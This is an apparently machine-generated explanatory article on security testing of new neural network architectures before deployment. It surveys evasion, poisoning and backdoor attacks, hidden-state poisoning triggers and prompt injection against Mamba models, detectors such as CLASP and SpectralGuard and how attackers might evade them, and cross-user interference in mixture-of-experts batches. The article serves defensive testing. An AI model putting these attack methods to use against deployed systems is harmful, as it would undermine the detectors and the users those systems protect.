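# Security testing of new neural network architectures before deployment

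## Architectures, trained models and the attacks that tests look for

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers set by training on examples. Security testing means attacking the network, or inspecting it for signs of tampering, before anyone relies on it. This matters most for malware detectors, intrusion detection, identity checks and military recognition systems, because someone benefits when these systems make mistakes. Engineers usually adopt a new network design because it is more accurate than the old one or cheaper to run, but neither property is evidence of how the design behaves under attack.

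### Architecture, trained model, deployed system

Suppose a company runs an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic and raises an alarm when a connection looks like a break-in. Older detectors matched traffic against signatures of known attacks. Encryption and growing traffic have made that approach largely ineffective, according to *Disentangling Multi-View Scanning in Mamba for Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026), and deep learning now dominates the task. The company's detector is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, and the company wants to replace it with a state space model, a newer design that handles long sequences with less computation.

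The architecture is the design of the network before training. It specifies the layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform. A trained model is an architecture together with the weights it learned from particular data, in this case the company's recorded traffic. Two trained models can share an architecture and differ in every weight. The deployed system is the trained model plus everything around it, which for the detector includes the software that captures traffic and groups it into sequences, the threshold above which a score triggers an alarm, and the analysts who read the alarms.

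How a system prepares its input can matter more than the neural network itself. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) compared ways of dividing network traffic into sequences for a transformer detector. Grouping traffic by communication session instead of by time window more than doubled the detector's Macro-F1, a score that balances missed attacks against false alarms and counts every class of traffic equally. Enlarging the transformer from 0.65 million to 3.38 million parameters brought no measurable gain. These results measure accuracy without an attacker targeting the detector, but an attacker's traffic would pass through the same grouping step, so a tester who feeds ready-made sequences straight into the transformer leaves that step untested.

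Only a trained model can classify inputs, so a claim that an architecture is weak or strong has to rest on models trained with it. A single model is limited evidence, because its faults may come from its training data.

The operator has ordinary reasons for switching, such as reducing computation. *X-SPUR* (2026), which builds a detector for the networks inside cars on a state space model named Mamba2, argues that processing long stretches of traffic with a transformer burdens a car's small control units, and that Mamba-based detectors have matched transformer accuracy on conventional internet traffic with far less computation. This is a good argument about speed, but it doesn't show whether the new detector is easier to fool than the old one.

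### How the three architectures process input

All three architectures below read a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of input. For a language model, a token is a word or part of one; for a detector, it might be a packet or a summary of one connection.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing a self-attention module followed by a small feed-forward network. In self-attention, every token draws information from the other tokens in the window, weighted by how well they match. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe attention as both effective and inefficient because it does not compress its context at all. The model stores a record for every earlier token, so memory grows in proportion to sequence length and computation grows with its square. A window of 1,000 tokens involves about a million pairings, and a window of 10,000 involves about a hundred million.

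A state space model keeps no such record. It carries the past forward in a hidden state of fixed size and updates that state once per token. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update used in Mamba-2 as

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ, with output yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

where xₜ is the current input, hₜ is the hidden state, and αₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state survives. Bₜ and γₜ determine how the new input enters the state, and Cₜ determines what the model reads out of it. If αₜ stayed at 0.9, about half a percent of a token's original contribution would remain after fifty further tokens. In practice αₜ does not stay put. The contribution of Gu and Dao was selectivity: the model computes several of these quantities from the current token, so it can hold on to one input and let another fade. Cost per token stays constant however long the sequence runs. The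 price is that anything the state has failed to keep is gone, and because the input governs what the state keeps, an attacker who writes part of the traffic has, at least in principle, some influence over what the detector forgets.

A mixture of experts usually keeps the attention module and replaces each block's feed-forward network with a set of smaller parallel networks, called experts (*Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, 2025). A router multiplies each token by a learned matrix to score every expert, then sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The model skips the other experts for that token, so it can hold many more weights without a matching rise in computation. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also covers a reversed scheme, in which each expert picks the tokens it will process.

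A single model can combine these designs. Lahoti and colleagues note that developers have recently put Mamba-2 layers into large hybrid models that match pure transformers at much higher efficiency. An operator who asks for "a state space model" may well get a network that also contains attention, so the test has to cover the network the operator actually receives.

### Why ordinary accuracy says little

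Researchers usually judge a detector by training it on part of a dataset and scoring it on the rest. *Time Series Based Network Intrusion Detection using MTF-Aided Transformer* (2025) uses an 80–20 split of a public dataset and reports F1 scores between 98.0 and 99.6 percent for its detector. The attacks in that dataset come from standard tools such as Nmap and Metasploit. They were recorded before the detector existed, so they were not designed to evade it.

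Accuracy on test data is an adequate measure where errors happen by accident. If a model that sorts photographs of flowers fails on one picture in a hundred, its users meet one failure in a hundred. In a security setting, someone gains by making the model err, and that attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker who finds one kind of intrusion that a detector misses will send that kind repeatedly. Even if the detector is 99 percent accurate on test data, that figure does not describe its performance on the attacker's traffic.

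In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025). People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. A random sample of honest users would not have contained so many of these inputs.

### Threat models

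A system may be secure against one attacker but not another, so a test begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers along the same lines in the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. The current edition dates from March 2025.

An attacker may want to break integrity, so that the model gives wrong answers of the attacker's choosing; break availability, so that other people cannot get timely and reliable service; or compromise privacy, by extracting information about the training data or the model. The intruder facing the company's detector mostly wants to break integrity, so that the detector labels his connection "benign".

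Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Few real intruders would have the detector's weights, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but they recommend analysing these attacks to check the worst case. Secrecy is also unreliable protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and often use the same attack successfully on the real target.

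An attacker's capability is what they can control or access. The NIST list includes control over some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, as well as query access. The last two are restricted for network traffic in ways that they are not for photographs. An intruder can change their own packets, but the altered traffic must still be valid and carry out the intrusion.

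### The attacks

Evasion takes place after training. The attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial input (more often an "adversarial example" in the literature). In *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Chen and Liu (2022) define the objective as finding, for a fixed model and an input x with true label y, a similar input to which the model assigns a label other than y. Much of the difficulty in testing comes from defining "similar", which can mean a small change in pixel values for an image but has to mean something else for an intrusion.

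Poisoning takes place before or during training. The attacker adds training samples, or alters existing ones or their labels, so that the trained model misbehaves. Some poisoning makes the model less accurate overall, which ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and leaves average accuracy almost unchanged.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In Chen and Liu's formulation, a backdoored model returns the correct label y on a clean input x, but returns the attacker's label t when the trigger Δ is added to that input (x + Δ). Ordinary testing misses a well-made backdoor because the model scores as high as a clean one on any test set without the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or by writing it into the network's weights or structure.

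Other attacks need only a line each:

- Model theft, or model extraction, uses queries to recover a model's architecture or weights, or to build a working equivalent, often as preparation for a stronger attack.
- Leakage of training data lets an attacker learn whether a given record was in the training set, or reconstruct some of what was there.
- Denial of service includes energy-latency attacks, which drive up the model's computing time and power use.

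Break-ins at the servers that host the model are a separate matter, which the NIST taxonomy leaves to conventional cybersecurity.

### Attacks on a model and attacks by means of one

Security testing, as the term is used here, examines whether an attacker can make a model fail. The term can also refer to testing whether a model can help an attacker harm someone else, for instance by writing malicious code. That second concern motivates much government testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Only the first concern applies to the company's detector, because it only produces a score for each connection.

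For generative models, the question of how easily a model can be attacked overlaps with the question of whether it can help someone harm others. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal for such systems, misuse enablement, in which someone deliberately gets around the owner's restrictions on a model's outputs. A jailbreak of this kind is an attack on the model that gets the attacker help with harming others. Evidence on one question still does not answer the other, because a model too weak to help any attacker may be very easy to fool, and a model that resists manipulation well may be dangerous if its own operator misuses it.

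### When each attack happens

Chen and Liu divide a model's life into training and deployment phases, and they count data collection and the choice of architecture as part of training. Splitting these phases further shows where each test belongs.

| Stage | What an attacker could do | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build a backdoor into the network's structure or its code | Review structure and code; attack trial models built from the design |
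| Data collection | Insert or relabel training samples | Check where data came from; look for outliers; measure the effect of deliberate poisoning |
| Training | Alter weights, training code or the randomness that training uses | Control and review changes; compare training runs |
| Release | Supply a ready-made model with a backdoor in it | Search the finished model for backdoors; attack it with full access; seek certificates (mathematical guarantees) |
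| Use | Send adversarial inputs; steal the model or its data by queries; slow it down | Attack the whole deployed system; monitor it; test again after changes |

The test that finds an attack may come at a later stage than the attack itself. For example, someone may poison the data months before training, and the effect may not be visible until the model is finished. The operator of the intrusion detector can change the architecture easily only at the design stage, but can measure almost nothing then without first training a model.

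A model may not be finished when training ends. Chen and Liu point out that developers often compress it or lower its numerical precision before deployment. The result is not quite the same model, so the final tests should run on the version that will be deployed.

Many security models keep learning once they are in use, so the sequence does not end there. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter, and how someone submitted near-identical samples of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, after which the VirusTotal service misclassified that family. Both systems updated continuously on the data they received, and the attackers made their poisoned samples after the initial release. If the company's new detector retrains every week on the traffic it monitors, it repeats data collection and training each time, with intruders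 supplying some of the data.

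## Which weaknesses belong to the architecture

An operator who replaces one architecture with another usually inherits the security tests written for the old one. The case for writing new tests rests on a short argument:

1. A new architecture can fail in ways that its predecessor could not.
2. Tests built for the predecessor do not look for those failures.
3. So a new architecture needs tests of its own.

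The conclusion follows if both premises hold, but neither is true of every design. Researchers have at least once credited an architecture with a security property that came mostly from other factors, which is a good reason to ask for careful evidence before calling any weakness architectural.

### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each of its early layers combines only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token and uses self-attention to combine information across all of them. Around 2021, as vision transformers caught up with convolutional networks on accuracy, several groups reported that the transformers were also much harder to fool.

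Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, thought these comparisons were unfair. A typical one compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, a transformer with about 86 million, and the two were also trained differently. Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs was almost equal, at 76.9 percent for ResNet-50 and 76.8 percent for DeiT-S.

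They then measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. When AutoAttack could shift each pixel by a thousandth of the full brightness range, the transformer DeiT-S scored 22.1 percent and ResNet-50 scored 17.8 percent. At the more usual limit of 4/255 of that range, both scored zero.

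Models can do better than zero after adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. DeiT-S still led after this training, with a robust accuracy of 35.50 percent against 26.41 percent for ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues then changed only ResNet-50's activation function, the simple function that each unit applies to its output. They replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function used in DeiT-S. ResNet-50's robust accuracy rose to 35.51 percent, essentially the same as that of DeiT-S.

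Bai and colleagues describe this as letting the convolutional network adopt the transformer's training recipe. The description is slightly odd, because an activation function is part of the architecture. ResNet-50's design did have a weakness, but it was in a small, easily replaced part and had little to do with convolution.

Training also affected robustness to a second attack, in which the attacker could paste textured patches over up to a tenth of the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7 percent and ResNet-50 scored 19.7 percent. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another, raised its score to 49.1 percent.

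The transformer kept one advantage after the matching. It did better on photographs that differed from the training data because of accidental changes such as fog or blur, and Bai and colleagues credited self-attention. A year later, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reported that redesigned convolutional networks could outperform transformers on such photographs as well.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, also studied shifted data and did not attack the models. They objected to matching the training recipes because Bai and colleagues had removed some of the transformer's usual training techniques, which made it underperform, while a practitioner would deploy it at its best. Pinto and colleagues kept each family's standard recipe and found "no clear winner".

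One of their experiments bears on whether self-attention makes a model less likely to rely on easy cues. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that either half revealed the label, and trained thirteen models on the pairs. After training, randomising the photograph left accuracy above 95 percent, but randomising the digit reduced it to between 48 and 53 percent, about chance. Both the convolutional networks and the transformers had relied on the digit, which was the easier cue.

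More recent work still disagrees:

- *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained models to six small image datasets, tuned every configuration separately and tested each under AutoAttack and under ordinary corruptions. Convolutional networks came out best on all six datasets. The models had at most about 90 million parameters, and the study warns that attention may do better at larger scales.
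- *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reaches the opposite ranking with a measure of how far a model relies on robust features, though it grants that the best convolutional networks can perform comparably.
- *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) sums up several earlier comparisons as largely empirical. They measured gaps in performance without analysing what attention does during adversarial training.

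The choice between convolution and attention seems to matter less for resistance to attack than people believed in 2021, and training seems to account for much of what they saw. Some effects clearly come from training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial inputs made against an adversarially trained model fool other models more often than inputs made against a normally trained one. This happened within each architecture family and across the two, so a tester who had looked only at transformers could easily have mistaken it for a transformer weakness.

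### How to run a matched comparison

A matched comparison tests two architectures trained on the same data, at the same size and by the same method. Size and method are both hard to define precisely.

Parameter count alone is a poor measure of a model's size. Pinto and colleagues point to two versions of one vision transformer, with about 307 million and 305 million parameters. The slightly smaller version needs roughly four times as much computation. A tester comparing architectures should match the models on either parameter count or computation, and report the other.

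Training two designs with "the same method" can mean using an identical recipe or giving each design the same tuning budget. With an identical recipe, any difference in results comes from the design, but the recipe may suit one design badly. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the convolutional recipe, it lost 8.4 points of robust accuracy under one attack, and ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), every adversarial training method did worse on the transformer ViT-B/16, which the study attributes to noisy gradients. Comparing the best results from equal tuning budgets answers the operator's practical question, but it mixes the merits of a design with how well people have learned to train it. Running both comparisons takes more work, but a ranking that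 holds in both is much more credible.

Many published comparisons match only some of the training and attack conditions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested two convolutional networks and two transformers with the same attacks at the same limit. But ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, a different optimizer and weaker augmentation than the other three, so a gap between them could come from its design or its training.

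Both designs should be tested under the same threat model, but each with an attack fitted to it (an adaptive attack), because a poorly fitted attack can make a design look more robust than it is. The survey *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models* (2023) observes that most comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks used attacks first devised for convolutional networks.

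The tester has to train each design several times, because robust accuracy varies with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose five models of design A, identical except for the seed, have robust accuracies of 38, 38, 40, 41 and 43 percent, and five models of design B have 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44. The averages are 40 and 42, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the 2-point gap is weak evidence that B is better. A tester who trained only one model of each might have gotten the 43 for A and the 40 for B, and concluded that A was better.

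Bai and colleagues report one figure per model in their main comparison, with no spread over seeds. The 9-point gap that closes after one substitution is probably too large to be noise, but the models' agreement afterwards to within a hundredth of a point is surely luck. The substitution is still the step most worth copying, because exchanging one component at a time between two designs shows where the difference comes from.

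Comparing a trained model with one that has random weights is another easy safeguard. An earlier version of *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Mamba model represented rising and falling markets almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00, and had an advantage over a transformer. Under proper controls, the score fell to 0.398, against 0.364 for an untrained Mamba model, and the advantage disappeared. The study is not about security, but a tester who inspects a model's internal signals could make the same mistake.

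There is less evidence on state space models. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) compared a vision transformer with a Mamba version on shifted images and found that the transformer did slightly better, but the test involved no attacker. Any matched comparison is also limited to attacks the tester already thought of, which tend to be attacks on the older design. Finding a failure that only the new design can have requires studying how that design works.

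### How a short input can overwrite a state space model's memory

Later text can reduce the attention a transformer gives to earlier text, but it cannot delete the model's record of that text. A state space model keeps no such record, so later text can erase the information it holds about earlier text.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies attacks in which the attacker places a short trigger in text that a trained model will read. Hidden-state poisoning is therefore a form of evasion and involves no tampering with training data.

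In the original Mamba, the update is

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ, with Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA) and Δₜ = softplus(Linear(xₜ))

Like αₜ in Mamba-2, Āₜ sets how much of the old state is kept. A is a diagonal matrix with negative entries on the diagonal, fixed after training. The model computes the step size, Δₜ, from the current token and uses the softplus function to keep it positive. Where A has an entry of −1, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99 percent of the corresponding part of the state, while a step size of 1.2 keeps 30 percent. An attacker cannot change A but can control the step size by choosing xₜ.

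The argument for overwriting goes in three steps:

1. Suppose that for some set of tokens, each one multiplies the size of the old state by at most ρ, a number below 1. After L such tokens in a row, the old state has shrunk from size ‖h‖ to at most ρᴸ‖h‖.
2. The last of these tokens also writes something new into the state, of size m.
3. The new contribution is larger than what remains of the old state once ρᴸ‖h‖ < m, which is certain when L > log(‖h‖/m) / (−log ρ).

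If the old state is a hundred times larger than the new contribution, four tokens are enough when ρ is 0.3, but it takes 44 when ρ is 0.9. The same bound applies to Mamba-2.

The derivation shows that overwriting is possible in principle. But it compares only sizes, so a small remnant of the old state might still carry usable information. It also does not show that a trained model's vocabulary contains tokens with a low enough ρ. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore searched for six-token strings that leave a model's first block in nearly the same state whether or not other text came before them. The two states had a cosine similarity of up to 0.997, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

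This explained only part of the damage. Most strings that a later search optimized for the first block harmed the model's answers less than plain sentences did. The damage tracked activity in the middle of the network much more closely, with a correlation of −0.97 between the score and the size of block 29's output. That figure comes from a handful of triggers, and Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that proving a cause would require changing only that block's activity.

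### The ROBENCH-25 benchmark

To measure the harm, Le Mercier and colleagues built ROBENCH-25, which tests whether a language model can still answer questions about a text after reading a trigger. It has two true-or-false questions for each of 120 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference, recent enough that the tested models should not have seen them in training. Each prompt contains, in order, one target abstract, the trigger (or nothing, in the clean condition), up to six unrelated abstracts, and a question about the target. Some prompts also carry a warning at the start or a reminder before the question. The test uses seven plain-language triggers, and the main results average over 120 random draws of abstracts. These draws vary the prompts but not the model, so they don't measure variation between training seeds.

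The score is (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5, with negative values set to zero, so guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The table gives the results without warnings or reminders. The averages and accuracy figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Design | Tuned to follow instructions | Clean score | Average over seven triggers | The same as accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
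| Mamba-2.8b | State space model | No | 0.242 | 0.091 | 62.1% → 54.5% |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | No | 0.033 | 0.053 | 51.7% → 52.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | Yes | 1.000 | 0.998 | 100% → 99.9% |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, seven-eighths Mamba blocks | Yes | 1.000 | 0.998 | 100% → 99.9% |

Mamba's skill score fell by 62 percent on average. When results from prompts with and without the defensive instructions were pooled, five of the seven triggers caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy, of 5.0 to 8.1 points. The effect is therefore real, but a 62 percent drop is smaller than it sounds because Mamba answered only about 62 percent of the questions correctly before the attack, and guessing would get 50 percent.

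The drop also does not seem to come from the model following an order to forget. In a follow-up, Mamba's accuracy fell by 5.4 points with a fabricated reply whose content was harmless, and by 7.5 points with a version that mentioned deleting information.

The comparison with transformers is harder to interpret. Pythia, the matched control, has the same number of parameters and the same training data as Mamba. The study's text reports that Pythia's score rose by 41 percent under the triggers, but its table implies a rise of about 59 percent. Either way, the score rose by only one percentage point and the model was close to guessing throughout, so the result can't show that transformers resist the attack. Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3-3B for that reason, and the triggers barely lowered its score. But SmolLM3-3B has had instruction tuning and Mamba-2.8b has not, and they know of no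 instruction-tuned open Mamba of similar size to compare it with. The comparison therefore confounds architecture with training, much as the early comparisons of image models did.

Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, matters more to operators because developers increasingly ship hybrids. The plain triggers did not affect it. One trigger from an automated search reduced its score to zero, but that trigger contained a special end-of-text marker and also collapsed Pythia's score. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that the failure was only partly due to the hidden state. Pythia's score was already near zero, however, and three instruction-tuned transformers resisted the same trigger, which supports their view that the hidden state played some part.

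A second piece of evidence about Jamba comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing for somebody else. On three tasks from an existing benchmark, a combined attack raised the success of injections from 0.490 to 0.743 on Jamba and from 0.403 to 0.510 on the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it on Llama-3.3-70B. However, the combined attack has several components. One of them, the fake reply, seems to cause most of the damage to Mamba's memory, but it multiplied success by about the same factor on Jamba (1.455) as on Llama-3.3-70B (1.463), which has no hidden state to overwrite. The absolute rise was larger on Jamba (0.223 against 0.126), but standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.18 make that difference hard to rely on.

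In the study, one trigger shifted the decoded text by a single character. A script that located the answer by counting characters would have cut off the answer's first letter, scored all 960 of Mamba's replies as wrong, and reported total collapse. When parsed correctly, the replies were 59.7 percent accurate, compared with 61.5 percent in the clean condition. Several transformers showed the same shift, which helped identify it as a fault in the test software.

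The mechanism is sound, and one small state space model shows a modest effect that is unlikely to be chance. It is unclear whether the weakness endangers the large hybrid models that companies deploy, but testing for it takes few resources, which is a better reason to test than the size of the published effect.

### Detectors for hidden-state attacks

Two groups have built detectors that look for the attack inside the network. Both can be used for testing as well as defence, because they show whether an input disturbs the hidden state even when the answer looks normal.

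*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) runs incoming text through a Mamba model before it reaches the main model. A conventional classifier then labels each token malicious or benign, using a list of numbers that summarises the outputs of 26 of Mamba's blocks for that token. The test corpus consists of 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: clean, with triggers inserted, and with harmless phrases inserted at the same places. CLASP separated tampered résumés from the others with an F1 score of 99.3 percent. The score averaged 91.6 percent when whole groups of structurally similar triggers were left out of training and used for testing.

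The lower figure is the better estimate of how the detector would perform in deployment, since attackers can write new triggers. Even that figure may overstate its performance. A third of the test documents contained an attack, and where attacks are rare, the same rate of false alarms would produce false alarms that far outnumber the true ones. All of the documents were résumés, and the team that built the detector also discovered the attack.

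*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the spectral radius of Āₜ in every layer. For Mamba, this is the largest fraction that any part of the state retains from one step to the next, and it is normally near 1. An attack with access to the model's gradients lowered it from 0.98 to 0.32 and cut accuracy by 42 to 53 points on several tasks. The detector's F1 score was 0.961 against attackers who ignored it and 0.842 against the strongest attacker who took it into account. Because the spectral radius measures only the best-preserved part of the state, an attacker could in principle erase most of the memory while keeping the radius high.

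Bonetto also argues that a monitor which sees only a model's outputs can't be enough. He claims in the introduction to prove that no such monitor can detect these attacks, but the theorem shows only that for each monitor, some input gets past it. This still favours testing with access to the model's internal state where the supplier allows it. SpectralGuard is a preprint by a single author, so its numbers need independent replication.

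### When one user's input changes another user's output

Mixtures of experts raise a different problem, because one user may be able to attack another. A company that serves a model usually processes several queries together, in a batch, to make full use of its hardware. Queries in the same batch can affect one another in a mixture of experts, whereas in a dense network, which sends every token through the same weights, they do so only through tiny rounding differences.

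The cause is a limit on how many tokens each expert can take from a batch. Engineers set this limit to avoid wasting memory and computation. With B queries of T tokens each, n experts and k experts per token, the limit is kCBT/n, where C is a margin the engineers choose. In a common routing scheme, the router assigns tokens to experts in batch order. When an expert is full, later tokens skip it or go to another expert. Suppose a batch contains two queries of two tokens each, all four tokens should go to the same expert, and that expert can take only two. The first query fills the expert, so it processes neither token of the second query.

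Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) showed in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* that an attacker can exploit this in what they call a toy setting. They gave Mixtral-8×7B, an open model with eight experts per layer, a one-line addition problem in a batch of eight queries. The attacker wrote the other seven queries and always placed the victim's last. Each expert could accept at most 38 of the batch's 96 tokens. The attacker's queries filled one expert, so the victim's token lost its place there, and the model's most likely answer changed from the right number to a wrong one.

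Almost all the test conditions favoured the attacker. The model started with only 25.9 percent confidence in the right answer, against about 20 percent in the wrong one. The attack failed when the victim's query came first or when each expert could accept half of the batch or more. Most importantly, Mixtral's default software doesn't limit how much each expert can accept, and it was not vulnerable until Hayes and colleagues added a limit.

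This weakness belongs only partly to the architecture. The design makes the failure possible, but whether it happens depends on the deployed system. The same weights were safe under one serving configuration and vulnerable under another, so a tester who receives only the model file cannot determine whether the deployed system is vulnerable.

Testers should therefore check that the output for a query does not change with other users' inputs in the batch. A tester runs a fixed set of queries alone, then in batches with different inputs and in different orders, using the real serving software and limits, and compares the outputs. The comparison needs some tolerance because hardware may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Random inputs will rarely fill an expert, so the tester should also include inputs that concentrate on the same experts as the query. Hayes and colleagues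 recommend a similar check as a live safeguard, running each sensitive query in two batch orders and investigating if the answers differ significantly. They also advise shuffling the batch and choosing a larger margin, and their attack failed against each of these measures.

If the answer to a query depends on an unrelated user's input, that is already a fault, so this test doesn't require anyone to invent an attack.

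### Whether older tests miss these failures

Both mechanisms support the claim that a new architecture can fail in ways its predecessor could not, even if the demonstrated harm is modest. The claim that older tests don't look for such failures needs some qualification.

In mixtures of experts, influence between users is clearly a weakness of the architecture. Tests that submit one query at a time cannot detect it, and testers of dense networks had little reason to test any other way.

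Hidden-state poisoning is less clear-cut. Le Mercier and colleagues based their plain-language triggers on strategies from an existing prompt injection benchmark that was developed with transformers in mind. The older tests therefore already contained much the same inputs, but they measured only whether the model carried out the attacker's instruction. Also measuring whether the model could still recall what it had read before would have helped a lot in finding this weakness.

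Testing a new architecture only with old attacks can also make it look safer than it is. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion language models, which need not write from left to right, resist most attacks built for older models but fail in another way.

A new architecture needs its own tests in addition to the existing ones. The existing tests are still necessary because convolutional networks and transformers turned out to share most of their weaknesses, and there is no obvious reason why the next pair of designs would not.

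### Deriving tests from a design

A tester can find new tests to try by reading the design and asking where it differs from its predecessor. Four questions cover the cases above. For each question, the tester writes down a property that the old design guaranteed, or that everyone assumed, and then tries to make the new design violate it.

| Question | Property to check | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What does the design store? | Earlier evidence survives later input | Put a fact early, attacker-written material after it, and a question about the fact at the end |
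| What does it route? | An attacker cannot keep a token from the parts of the network it needs | Record which parts process each token; look for inputs that overload one part or divert tokens from it |
| What does it share between users? | One user's output does not depend on another user's input | Run the same query alone and in many batches and orders |
| What does it decode in a new order? | Safeguards hold in whatever order the output appears | Repeat the old attacks, then write new ones that take account of the order |

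The company with the intrusion detector needs to check that its new state space model still recognises an intrusion after processing traffic that the intruder controls. The tester takes recorded intrusions whose signs come early, inserts traffic that an intruder could plausibly send, and measures how many the detector still catches. Le Mercier and colleagues tested only language models, so the detector could pass or fail this test.

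Two controls are needed to interpret the result. The first inserts ordinary traffic of the same length as the attack traffic. Any fixed-size memory loses some information over a long sequence, so only the loss beyond this baseline is due to the attack. The second runs the identical sequences through a transformer trained on the same data, with several seeds for each design. If both detectors fail equally, the problem is real but was not caused by the change of architecture, so switching back will not fix it.

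The tester can start with ordinary inputs, which often reveal a broken property with little effort, and then move to inputs that an attacker has optimized within the threat model. While reading the design, the tester can also look for components that serve no evident purpose, since someone can write a backdoor into an architecture. These tests and checks will miss failures that nobody can foresee from the design, so tests that attack the whole system without a theory of how it might fail are still useful.

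The questions apply to the network and the serving software that the operator will run. A new batch size or a new limit on the experts can change what users share, so the tester needs to go through the questions again after such a change, even if the weights are the same.

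## Measuring resistance to adversarial inputs

Robust accuracy is the usual measure of resistance to adversarial inputs. Testers cannot compute it exactly for most networks of useful size, so they estimate it by attacking the model. If the attack is weak, the estimate will be too high.

### Robust accuracy and why attacks overstate it

For n test inputs and a limit ε, robust accuracy is

R(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min 1[f(z) = yᵢ], with the minimum taken over all z in S(xᵢ) = {z ∈ D : d(xᵢ, z) ≤ ε}

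xᵢ is a test input, yᵢ is its true label, and f(z) is the label the trained model f assigns to an input z. D is the set of valid inputs, such as images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and d measures how far an altered input is from the original. S(xᵢ) therefore contains every version of xᵢ that the threat model allows. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an input counts as robust only if the model is right on every member of S(xᵢ).

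Most research on images measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value. A common limit is 8/255, about 3 percent of the brightness range. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, and each can take up to 17 levels within this limit, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the image. That is too many to test them all, so an attack has to search for a version that the model gets wrong.

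If an attack finds a change of size at most ε that makes the model misclassify an input, that input is not robust. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the search was too weak, and the test result is the same either way. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on R(ε), the fraction of inputs that are robust at ε. Adding more attacks, and counting an input as robust only when all of them fail, can lower this figure, but it remains an upper bound.

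Occasionally a certificate, a mathematical guarantee for a given limit on changes to the input, also supplies a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports a measured robust accuracy of 93.96 percent for a model of handwritten digits with a certified minimum of 93.32 percent, so the true value lies between the two. Most networks have no useful lower bound.

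### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for a tester with full access to the model. It works as follows:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label.
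3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, the gradient shows whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss, and how quickly.
4. Move every pixel value by a small step η in the direction that increases the loss.
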